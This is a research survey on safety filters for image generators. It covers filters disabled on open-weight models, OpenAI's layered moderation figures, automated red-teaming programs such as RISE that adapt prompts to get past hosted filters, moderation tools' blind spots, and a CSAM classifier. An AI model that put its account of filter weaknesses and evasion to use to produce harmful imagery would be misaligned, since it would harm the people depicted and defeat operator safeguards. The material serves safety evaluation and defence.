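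The developers acknowledged to Rando and colleagues that the filter was far from perfect, and said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit material. The team accepted that as a valid reason but thought the drawback was too serious, because people who built applications on the model could not tell that they needed another filter for violence. The developers had added the filter three days before the public release, after they had begun giving the model to researchers.

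The checker also blocked some harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blacked out 8 of 15 results. It blocked none when they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to one of the blocked concepts.

The filter seems to block few harmless pictures in ordinary use. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) describes a large collection of pictures generated from single terms such as "soccer ball". The filter blacked out 4,620 of them, or 1.76%, and some of those were mistakes, including pictures for "system clock". Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, write that safety filters and nudity detectors can wrongly flag as many as 99% of harmless pictures. That figure can't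 apply to this filter on everyday requests if it blacked out fewer than 2% of all the pictures in the collection.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a public challenge in which people submitted prompts and the unsafe pictures that image generators had made from them. Other people then rated the pictures. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 40% of the pictures that the raters considered unsafe and about 4% of those they considered safe. It missed so many unsafe pictures partly because the challenge also covered violence, stereotypes and hate, which the checker was not designed to detect.

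*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) explains that the checker works independently of the Stable Diffusion models and had no part in their training. Anyone running the model at home can therefore leave the checker out, and researchers who want to study the generator itself routinely do.

### Five models with their filters off

The most detailed recent evidence on models without filters comes from *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), a study from the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH) in Greece. The researchers tested five open-weight models. Three were standard releases: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. The other two, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, are community variants, which users made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The researchers disabled any safety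 checkers and otherwise kept the default settings.

An open-weight language model created the prompts by rewriting each caption from a set of real news photographs as a request for one of five kinds of harmful picture: gore, sexual content, hate speech, harmful stereotypes or self-harm. Most of the rewritten prompts were blunt. Depending on the category, between 46% and 96% contained profanity, compared with 0.7% of the original captions. The study therefore tests how the models respond to open requests for harmful content, many of which a prompt filter would probably have stopped.

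The team also generated pictures from the original captions as a control. Eight annotators then rated 1,500 pictures, 250 for each of the five harmful categories and 250 from the original captions. They cast 6,000 votes, with at least four for each picture. They rated every picture for all five kinds of harm as safe, mild, moderate or extreme, based on how graphic it was and whether it seemed to promote the harm. The team averaged the votes and counted an average of mild or higher as unsafe.

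The table shows how often the pictures contained the kind of harm the prompt requested. The last column shows how often the same harm appeared in pictures made from ordinary captions.

| Harm requested | Mild or worse | Moderate or extreme | Ordinary captions, mild or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% | 0.4% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% | 0.8% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% | 2.0% |
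| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% | 3.2% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% | 0.0% |

With no filter running, at least 96.8% of the pictures made from ordinary captions were safe on every measure. Someone who switches off the filter and asks for ordinary news scenes should rarely see anything harmful. Most of the danger comes from giving an unfiltered model a harmful request.

The rate for hate speech depends heavily on whether mild pictures count. Annotators rated a picture as mild when its connection with hate required interpretation, for example because a coded symbol was not immediately obvious. If only moderate and extreme pictures count, the rate falls from 46.0% to 27.6%. The rate for gore hardly changes, because annotators rated nearly half of all the gore pictures as extreme.

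The low figure for self-harm understates how many of those pictures were harmful. Annotators saw self-harm in only 34.5% of the pictures made from self-harm prompts but saw violence or gore in 71.9%. The models often drew blood and injuries without making it clear that people had hurt themselves. Similarly, 34.1% of the pictures made from stereotype prompts contained hate speech. A rate that counts only the requested harm can miss many pictures that are harmful in another way.

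The CERTH annotators agreed closely about sexual content and violence, with a kappa of about 0.85 for each, and less closely about stereotypes (0.62) and hate speech (0.61). Agreement was much lower in the RISE data, where kappa for nudity was at most 0.57. The CERTH annotators had detailed written definitions for each level, and many of their pictures were easy to classify. They also shared a Greek cultural background, which may have led them to agree about stereotypes that people elsewhere would see differently.

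Some of the sexual pictures resembled real people, because many news captions name someone. The study doesn't count these separately, so it gives no rate for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Annotators rated 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful pictures as clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. An unrealistic picture can still humiliate the person it shows, but it is less likely to pass for a news photograph.

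### Differences between the models

The next table breaks the rates down by model, again counting mild pictures as unsafe.

| Harm requested | SDXL | Juggernaut-XL | AbsoluteReality | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 74% | 96% | 84% | 98% | 94% |
| Sexual content | 32% | 50% | 54% | 36% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 28% | 36% | 32% | 70% | 62% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 34% | 40% | 46% | 66% | 36% |
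| Self-harm | 22% | 28% | 4% | 58% | 60% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Each is based on about 50 pictures, so one picture moves it by two points. The 95% margin of error for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent pictures is roughly

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 50% based on 50 pictures, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The category rates in the first table are more precise, with margins of about six points or less, because they combine 250 pictures. The gap between hate speech (46.0%) and stereotypes (43.6%) is still too small to show whether hate speech is easier to produce. The study's tables are also slightly inconsistent, since its figures by model average 44.4% for stereotypes instead of 43.6%, a difference of about two pictures.

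Some differences between models are probably too large to be due to chance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced hateful pictures for 70% of the hate prompts, compared with 28% for SDXL. FLUX.1-dev produced sexual content about twice as often as SDXL.

SDXL and Juggernaut-XL are the study's only pair of a base model and its direct variant, so comparing them is its best test of whether community fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce sexual content. SDXL produced sexual content in 16 of 50 pictures (32%), and Juggernaut-XL did so in 25 of 50 (50%). This 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it is slightly too small to be clear. It is in the expected direction, though, and a gap of this size would have been fairly convincing with twice as many pictures.

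Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that community variants are particularly vulnerable to sexual prompts. The human ratings only weakly support this, since the highest rate, 66%, came from FLUX.1-dev, a standard release. Results from an automatic moderation tool fit the conclusion better. On the study's full set of images, the tool flagged 32.6% of Juggernaut-XL's pictures for sexual prompts and 10.6% of SDXL's. But it flagged only 10.4% of FLUX.1-dev's, so it doesn't detect the same share of sexual pictures from every model. This may be because FLUX.1-dev's pictures were more often suggestive than explicit, in which case the variants could produce explicit pictures more often even though their overall rates are lower.

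A model without a filter may produce few harmful images because it fails to draw what the prompts describe, rather than because its developers made it safe. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* tested this with 50 harmful prompts taken from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures or only lettering 80% of the time. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, it still did so 75.5% of the time, so the harmful wording was not the main cause. A moderation service classified nearly all of the damaged pictures from the harmful prompts as safe.

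In the CERTH study, the same model had the highest rates of gore, hate speech and stereotypes. The difference is probably due to the prompts, since the 4chan posts were slangy and hard to picture, whereas each CERTH prompt described one scene in simple words. A model that seems fairly safe when tested on confusing prompts can be among the worst on clear ones.

All five models are also fairly old, and the study used only English prompts and weighted the models equally. Its averages therefore don't represent the newest models or what most people use.

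### The same model with its filter on and off

The CERTH study didn't test any model with its filter on, so it measures what the models can produce but not how much of that output a filter would have stopped. The difference between 0.8% and 47.6% for sexual content comes from changing the prompt, not from removing the filter.

To measure the effect of removal, researchers need to compare the same model with and without its filter on the same prompts. For an output filter, the expected result is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share $r_{\text{off}}$ of the generated pictures is harmful and that the filter catches a share $R$ of these, its recall. If a blocked picture counts as harmless, the harmful output rate with the filter on is

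$$r_{\text{on}} = r_{\text{off}} \times (1 - R).$$

Switching the filter off multiplies the rate of harmful images by $1/(1-R)$, where $R$ is the filter's recall. With a recall of 90%, the user sees ten times as many harmful images. With a recall of 40%, as in the Adversarial Nibbler data, the user sees only about 1.7 times as many. If the filter doesn't cover a kind of harm, the rate of that harm stays the same.

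The measured effect of switching off the filter also depends on how researchers identify harmful pictures. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* used the Stable Diffusion checker to do this. If researchers used the same checker to compare pictures made with the filter on and off, the filter would appear perfect, because the checker would not flag the harmful pictures that the filter missed.

*SafeGen* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without its official filter on the same four sets of prompts, and used a different detector, NudeNet, to count the exposed body parts in the resulting pictures. The prompt sets were the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, a large set based on captions of pornographic pictures, and two sets of adversarial prompts that an algorithm had optimised to get past safeguards.

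| Prompts | Detected body parts removed by the filter | Increase when the filter is off |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual prompts | 74.7% | 4.0 times |
| Captions of pornographic pictures | 72.9% | 3.7 times |
| Adversarial prompts, pseudo-words | 71.4% | 3.5 times |
| Adversarial prompts, natural words | 71.2% | 3.5 times |

The last column is calculated from the middle one. If the filter removes 74.7% of the body parts, 25.3% remain, so switching it off multiplies the number visible by $1/0.253 \approx 4.0$. For the pornographic captions, NudeNet found 4,533 exposed parts without the filter, which implies about 1,230 with it. So for sexual requests to this 2022 model, switching off the filter let through roughly three and a half to four times as much detected nudity. With the filter on, about a quarter of the detected nudity still got through.

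These figures count exposed body parts rather than pictures. One picture can contain several, so the share of nude pictures that the filter blocked could be higher or lower. NudeNet's categories in this test also include bellies, which would make the filter look less effective than it is, because there is little reason for a filter for explicit content to block them. NudeNet and the filter probably both miss some nudes in unusual styles. If they miss the same pictures, the test overstates how much the filter catches.

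In 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the same four percentages for the filter, down to the decimals, so their table is unlikely to be an independent replication.

A survey of 82 adults in *SafeGen* shows another problem with counting body parts. Participants looked at pictures generated under different safeguards and said how many were sexually explicit. Two methods that change how the picture forms had removed more detected nudity than the filter on most prompt sets, but participants still considered many of the resulting pictures explicit. The researchers suggest that these methods may clothe a body while leaving the rest of a sexual scene intact. An output filter instead hides the whole picture whenever it acts.

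For newer models, the nearest evidence comes from *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. The models tested included Bagel, Janus Pro and TokenFlow, which are open-weight and handle both language and images. The researchers disabled the models' external safeguards, then applied a separate detector for unsafe images to the output. This compares filtered and unfiltered output from the same models, though it doesn't test each model's own filter. The researchers generated ten images for each of 30 prompts, which covered sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, and used a commercial moderation service to judge the results.

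| Model | Harmful output rate without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Janus Pro | 61.3% | 44.3% |
| TokenFlow | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Bagel | 47.3% | 26.7% |

(The figures for Bagel come from a shorter version of the prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.)

Leaving out the detector raised the rate by about 1.5 times for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 1.4 times for Janus Pro and 1.8 times for Bagel, and made no difference for TokenFlow. These effects are much smaller than the one in *SafeGen*, probably in part because the prompts covered several kinds of harm, while the detector mainly recognises sexual content. TokenFlow fits that explanation because, according to the study, it can't produce explicit imagery, so the detector would have had almost nothing to flag.

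A filter like the one from 2022 could have hidden many of the sexual pictures in the CERTH figures, but it would have hidden little of the gore, because none of its 17 concepts describes violence. With such a filter on, the gore rate would probably have stayed close to 89%.

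## How much do classifier filters block when users cannot remove them?

Users of a hosted service can't switch off its filters and can only look for requests that get past them. OpenAI has published detailed figures on how well such filters work for its own image generators, whose weights it does not release. The figures are also relevant to open-weight models, because any company that runs one on its own servers can set up the same kind of filters.

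### The layers around ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes several checks on each request. Safety classifiers check the request first, and the service refuses it if they find that it breaks the rules. If the request passes, a "safety reasoning model" checks all the text and images about to enter the image generator. OpenAI trained this model to reason about its content policies. The same model then checks the finished image, and the user sees it only if it passes.

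OpenAI kept this arrangement for the next version, released in September. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an added check that evaluates an uploaded picture and the written request together. This helps with editing, where an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding instruction can combine to form an abusive request.

The reasoning model works from written policies, so it is easier to extend to new kinds of harm than the 2022 Stable Diffusion checker, which has 17 fixed concepts. Before releasing Images 2.0, for example, OpenAI tried to make it produce infographics that would help a novice create dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the results were accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI then wrote a policy for such images, which a nudity detector would not have flagged, and had the reasoning model apply it to all of the generator's inputs and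 outputs.

### From 3,112 pictures to 27

To test the whole system, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules on violence, sexual content and other subjects. It generated one picture from each prompt without letting the filters block any. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus as the verdict. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating pictures would have been caught by the "prompt layer", which checks the request, and which by the "image layer", which checks the picture.

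| Images 2.0, standard mode | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 3,112 | |
| Violated the rules | 685 | 22.0% of all pictures |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 | 87.3% of violating pictures |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 | 77.2% of violating pictures |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 8.8% of violating pictures |
| Caught by either layer | 658 | 96.1% of violating pictures |
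| Missed by both | 27 | 3.9% of violating pictures |

The image layer caught 598 of the 685 violating pictures, and the prompt layer would have stopped 60 of the remaining 87. That left 27 of 3,112 pictures, so the filters reduced the harmful output rate from 22.0% to 0.87%, a factor of about 25. By comparison, switching off the Stable Diffusion checker let through only about four times as much detected nudity. The two tests counted different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that filters have improved a great deal since 2022.

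The two layers overlap heavily, with 469 pictures caught by both. If their misses were independent, both would miss $12.7\% \times 22.8\% \approx 2.9\%$ of the violating pictures, or about 20. Both missed 27, so each layer is slightly more likely to miss a picture that the other missed.

Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing and often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture. OpenAI ran the same prompts through it repeatedly, for 6,944 attempts in total, and only 6.7% produced a violating picture before filtering. The filters missed 12.5% of those pictures, three times the share they missed in standard mode. Even so, only 0.84% of attempts produced a violating picture that got past the filters, almost the same rate as in standard mode. The thinking mode had probably already avoided the most blatant pictures, leaving subtler ones that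 were harder to detect. A filter's recall therefore depends on the model that generates the pictures, and a company can't assume that a filter will catch 96% of harmful pictures from a different model.

The grader is the weakest part of this test. OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader's judgments match people's. If the grader and the filters miss the same harmful pictures, those pictures count as safe. The grader marked 2,427 pictures as safe. If 30 of them were harmful and the filters would also have missed them, the true final rate would be more than double the reported one.

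### Later versions on a fixed set of prompts

For the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI tested its two new models, Sunburst and Flare, on one fixed set of adversarial prompts, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. It grouped the prompts by outcome.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

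OpenAI notes that none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, although they appear to show steady progress. It used McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the prompts where their results differ. The gains in safe pictures were significant on that test. The new models are therefore better at answering difficult requests with something harmless, but the evidence that they let fewer harmful pictures through is still weak.

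Images 2.0's rate of harmful pictures after filtering was 0.87% in the April test and 1.64% in this one. That difference is larger than the gap between Images 2.0 and its successor. OpenAI doesn't explain it, but may have changed the prompts, the grader or the filters.

The results by category rest on very few pictures. On sexual prompts, the rate was 2.07% for Images 2.0 and 0.52% for Sunburst, which implies four pictures and one picture, respectively, out of 193 prompts. The 2.56% rate for extremism on Images 2.0 appears to be a single picture out of 39.

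Sunburst depends on its filters far more for sexual prompts than for hate prompts. It produced a safe picture for 87.7% of the hate prompts, and the filters blocked another 11.9%. For sexual prompts, it produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 89.1%. If those filters failed, the rate of harmful output could rise much more for sexual content than for hate.

These rates already describe an older version. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. OpenAI says in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people now create 4 billion images a week with its products. Multiplying that number by 1.09% would not give a valid count of harmful pictures, because ordinary requests are very different from the test prompts. But if one request in 1,000 were as adversarial as the test set, a rate of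 1.09% would still let through about 44,000 harmful pictures a week.

### What outside red-teamers found

OpenAI chose the prompts, the grader and the definition of harm for its own tests. Kharlapenko and colleagues, who work for another company, used an automated program called RISE to attack hosted systems from outside. They report human-checked attack success rates of up to 13% on DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

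The 13% counts prompts that produced at least one harmful picture in three tries. The share of harmful pictures could therefore be as low as 4.3%, if each of those prompts produced one, or as high as 13%, if each produced three. If every picture carried the same independent risk, the share would be about 4.5%. So OpenAI's filters may not let through eight times as much as the company reports.

The prompts differ even more than the counting methods. OpenAI wrote its test set in advance, whereas RISE adapts to the system it is attacking and then uses the approaches that worked best. Its rate is therefore closer to what a persistent, capable attacker might achieve than to the result of a fixed test. The 13% figure is also the highest of several results. But Kharlapenko and colleagues counted only explicit violations, mainly nudity in their comparisons, while OpenAI counted any violation of its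 rules. A broader definition would have raised the RISE figure.

Both sets of results are consistent with filters that stop most attempts but not a determined attacker. Operators can also change hosted systems, an advantage that no fixed test can measure. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 adversarial prompts from another research project. By their automatic judge, 0.8% worked on DALL-E 3 and none on the newer GPT-Image-2. They also found that operators had often blocked prompts that people had once used successfully.

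### A loose and a strict threshold

In another experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues kept the generator the same and changed how strict the filter was. They ran images from an open-weight model, FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores each picture between 0 and 1 for sexual content. The filter blocks pictures that score above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, it blocks only pictures it rates as very likely to be sexual, while at 0.05 it also blocks those it rates as only slightly likely to be.

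The team trained an older red-teaming program, Curiosity, against the loose filter, using a reliable judge to reward it for harmful pictures. It then succeeded in 13.0% of images at the loose threshold and in none at the strict one. A second program, modelled on FGPI, fell from 8.3% to zero. (The resemblance between this 13.0% and RISE's 13% is a coincidence. An automatic judge scored these pictures, and each one counts separately.)

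The zero overstates how much protection a strict threshold gives. Both programs had learned to beat the loose filter and were tested on the strict one only at the end. When the researchers trained them against the strict filter directly, they still scored zero, this time because such programs learn from their successes and had almost none. Their failure doesn't show that the strict filter blocks every harmful picture, and a few did pass it when the researchers used prompts written by people.

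The experiment shows that tightening a filter can defeat attacks that previously worked, without any change to the generator. It doesn't show how this would affect ordinary users, because the researchers don't report how many harmless pictures a threshold of 0.05 would block. A beach photograph or a classical nude could easily score above that threshold.

### Moderation tools on pictures from open models

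Few companies have a filter like OpenAI's reasoning model, and many would use someone else's moderation tool. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested three such tools on the 1,500 pictures from open-weight models that their annotators had rated: ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier with downloadable weights, and two hosted services, the OpenAI Moderation API and Amazon Rekognition. The table gives precision, then recall, at a cut-off of 0.5.

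| Harm | ShieldGemma | OpenAI Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.0% / 20.1% | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% |
| Violence or gore | 59.3% / 37.2% | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% |
| Self-harm | 9.4% / 58.5% | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% |
| Hate speech | 22.4% / 56.0% | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100% / 6.8% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 9.9% / 31.7% | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0% / 0% |

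No tool caught more than 71% of any kind of harm. OpenAI's tool was almost always right when it flagged a picture as sexual, but it missed about 70% of the sexual pictures. Rekognition caught far more of them but also raised many false alarms. ShieldGemma had poor precision in every category except violence.

The tools would perform somewhat better in practice than these figures suggest. Pictures that annotators rated "mild" counted as harmful, though a commercial service may deliberately allow them. ShieldGemma and the OpenAI tool have no separate categories for hateful or stereotyped pictures, so the researchers used each tool's highest score in any category. They also tested only the finished pictures, without filtering the crude prompts behind them.

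A tool may have low recall because it cannot distinguish harmful pictures from harmless ones, or because it distinguishes them well but uses too high a cut-off, which is easy to fix. To separate these causes, the researchers calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a random harmful picture a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

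For self-harm, the OpenAI tool has a recall of 14.9% but an AUC of 0.95. It ranks the pictures very well, so an operator could catch many more of the harmful ones by lowering the cut-off. The same is true of sexual content, where its AUC is 0.92. This fits the threshold experiment with FLUX.2, in which a much lower cut-off on an OpenAI moderation classifier stopped every attempt by the two trained programs.

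For harmful stereotypes, all three tools had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.49, which is no better than guessing, so no cut-off would help. They were only slightly better at detecting hate speech, where ShieldGemma had the highest AUC at 0.64. Some of the images that passed all three tools contained recognisable references to hate groups. Misspelt or distorted lettering may have kept the tools from detecting part of the meaning.

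### Harmless pictures that filters block

Both of OpenAI's tests count a blocked request as a safe outcome, so a filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score. Judging a filter also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless requests, but neither OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 nor its card for Images 2.5 gives that rate.

The best substitute comes from the CERTH study, in which Giakoumoglou and colleagues also ran the tools on pictures made from ordinary news captions. Nearly all of these pictures were harmless. Depending on the generator, the OpenAI tool flagged at most 0.2% of them as sexual and 0.1% to 0.8% as violent. Rekognition flagged 1.4% to 2.3% as violent. Annotators found violence in only 0.4% of the caption pictures they rated, so most of Rekognition's flags were probably mistakes.

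False alarms are much more common on difficult pictures. The published precision and recall imply that ShieldGemma wrongly flagged as sexual about 25% of the roughly 1,300 rated pictures without sexual content, Rekognition about 5% and the OpenAI tool about 0.1%. Many of these pictures were gory or otherwise offensive, so an operator might have wanted to block them anyway.

When nearly all requests are harmless, even a filter with a low false alarm rate can block more harmless pictures than violent ones. Take a hypothetical service that makes a million pictures a day, of which 1% are violent. A filter with Rekognition's recall of 63.4% would catch 6,340 of the 10,000 violent pictures. If it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the other 990,000, it would also block 14,850 harmless ones. Only about 30% of the blocked pictures would be violent, compared with 93.7% of those Rekognition flagged for violence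 in the study, where about a third of all the pictures were violent.

Operators can respond to this by letting customers choose how strict the moderation is. OpenAI's image models offer developers a default level and a much more permissive one. Operators can also make the generator better at producing a harmless picture, so that the filters have less to block. On hate prompts, Images 2.0 produced a safe picture 82.7% of the time and Sunburst 87.7%. The blocked share fell from 16.9% to 11.9%, and the rate of harmful pictures stayed at 0.36%.

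### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

Services have traditionally found CSAM by hash matching, which compares each upload with a list of digital fingerprints that investigators have made from known images. This can stop someone from uploading a known image for editing, but it can't recognise a newly generated image, because its fingerprint isn't on any list. Detecting new images requires a classifier, and Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five classifiers for previously unseen CSAM are on the market.

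On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released another classifier, which estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and gives a separate signal for whether the image may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States, helped train and evaluate it.

OpenAI does not publish the classifier's weights. Organisations apply for access and use it for free through OpenAI's API. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Someone who runs a generator privately at home would not qualify. ROOST makes free online safety tools and has connected the classifier to one of them, Coop, which handles both review and reporting.

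OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would cut the work of people who review every flagged image by about half. The flagged images were also about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from finding roughly the same number of abusive images among about half as many flags.

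Early users of the classifier measured different things. At fal, a company that runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This measures precision and doesn't show how much the classifier missed. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall for only that type of material.

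The classifier detects abusive images of some groups of children less reliably than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups. It missed two and a half to four times as large a share of those images. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and note that the makers of rival classifiers publish no such figures, so nobody can tell whether those classifiers do better. One of the writers, Camille François, works at ROOST. ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

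### An open-weight model behind a company's own filters

A company that hosts an open-weight generator can build most of these layers with existing tools. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model for text and images, which could check both prompts and generated images. For CSAM, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists classifiers from Thorn and Google, sources of hash lists, and a matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation that needs little technical skill.

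A company with the same layers may get worse results because its generator may send far more harmful pictures to the filters. The five open-weight models in the CERTH study drew gore for 89.2% of the gore prompts. If an output filter caught 68.6% of those pictures, which is the OpenAI tool's recall for violence, about 28% of the requests would still produce a gory picture. Adding a prompt filter that independently caught 77.2% of the remainder, the share that OpenAI's prompt layer caught in its own test, would lower the rate to about 6%. To reach the 0.87% that OpenAI measured for Images 2.0, the filters would together have to catch 99% of the gore. These figures come from different prompts and definitions of harm, so they give only a rough idea of the gap, but they suggest that a host should start with a reasonably safe generator.

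A moderation tool's default settings are also a poor guide. A host could instead label a sample of its own generator's pictures and use it to set a separate cut-off for each kind of harm. For sexual content and self-harm, the CERTH results suggest that a cut-off below 0.5 would catch many more harmful pictures, and the host could use the sample to count how many harmless ones would be blocked. For hate and stereotypes, changing the cut-off won't fix a tool that can hardly distinguish harmful pictures from harmless ones. The host would need a model that can apply a written policy, human reviewers, or both.

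A host can also monitor how people use its service. If someone tries hundreds of prompts against its filter, the host has a record of them and can block the ones that worked. It can also suspend accounts. OpenAI, for example, suspends some accounts when it finds repeated attempts to obtain dangerous biological information.

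## Does removing unsafe images from the training data make a model safe?

In tests so far, removing unsafe images from the training data has reduced harmful output, sometimes by half or more, but has not made any model safe on its own. The method suits open-weight models because, unlike a safety filter, it leaves no component to switch off. *Video Deepfake Abuse* recommends it for that reason, but acknowledges that enough fine-tuning can always add the missing content.

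### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The first versions of Stable Diffusion learned from web pictures with little filtering. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0, trained on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned web pictures. According to *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company removed adult content using a classifier from LAION, the organisation that made the collection. The classifier estimates how likely a picture is to be unsafe. Microsoft, which offers the later version 2.1 in its model catalogue, gives the cut-off as 0.1. At that setting, the filter also discards many pictures that the classifier rates as probably harmless.

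Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said the company removed NSFW ("not safe for work", here mostly sexual) images from Stable Diffusion v2's training data to protect children. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He added that users could put such content back by fine-tuning, and that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it.

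Some users called the change censorship, and one group planned to raise money for a model without restrictions. Users had also lost features unrelated to nudity. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to depict celebrities and no longer imitated named artists on request. Mostaque blamed those losses on a new text encoder trained on different data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the filter itself "dramatically cut down" the number of people in the training data, which made it harder to get good pictures of people. Version 2.1, released in December, used a looser filter that still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes.

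Several teams compared version 2.0 with the unfiltered version 1.4. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran the 4,703 I2P prompts and used a nudity detector to count pictures with exposed body parts. Schramowski and colleagues ran the same prompts but judged the pictures with Q16 and NudeNet combined. They also repeated their experiment with prompts that paired a short phrase about the body with the names of 50 countries. The table shows the count from Gandikota and colleagues first, then the results from Schramowski and colleagues.

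| What the researchers counted | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with exposed body parts, all I2P prompts | 796 | 417 |
| Nude pictures, country prompts | 36% | 12% |
| Inappropriate pictures, sexual I2P prompts | 35% | 29% |
| Inappropriate pictures, all I2P prompts | 39% | 40% |

The filter seems to have worked fairly well on what it targeted. The number of pictures with exposed body parts fell by 48%, and the share of nude pictures for the country prompts fell by two thirds. The two lower rows show much less improvement because Q16 also flags violence and other disturbing content, which the filter was not designed to remove. Q16 also raises many false alarms, which would hide part of any real decrease.

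Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) used the same prompts and two classifiers in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* and measured a fall from 29% to 23% on sexual prompts. They concluded that filtering had helped only slightly. Version 2.1 scored 22% despite its looser filter.

*ART* offers only weak evidence that filtering had no effect. Its harmless-looking prompts on sexual themes succeeded 61.1% of the time on the unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 61.7% of the time on the filtered version 2.1. But a success meant that any of six detectors flagged any of five pictures, and the detectors gave conflicting results about which model was worse. The Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged 78 pictures from version 1.5 and 46 from version 2.1, while another detector flagged 93 and 138. The system also wrote different prompts for each model.

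Brack and colleagues argue that developers should leave unsafe images in the training data, because a model that has learned what they look like can steer away from them. When they added a steering method to the unfiltered version 1.4, its harmful output rate on sexual prompts fell from 29% to 5%, compared with 23% for the filtered model without steering. The argument is a good one when a model runs on a hosted service, where the operator controls the steering. Someone who downloads the model can leave the steering out, which returns the rate to 29%.

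*Video Deepfake Abuse* counts 37,075 community variants of Stable Diffusion 1.x tagged as NSFW on the model-sharing site CivitAI, but only 186 of version 2.x. Most of the difference comes from the general unpopularity of 2.x, because people made far fewer variants of it for any purpose. The reported ratio of NSFW variants to others was 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x, which implies about 76,000 other variants of 1.x and 930 of 2.x. The lower ratio suggests that 2.x was also less attractive for explicit material in particular. The filter may have contributed to the model's unpopularity, since one Reddit user quoted in the paper said people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not make NSFW content. They could keep using the older versions, whose files were already public.

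These comparisons don't isolate the filter's effect, because Stability AI changed the text encoder at the same time. Isolating it requires training the same model several times and changing only the training images.

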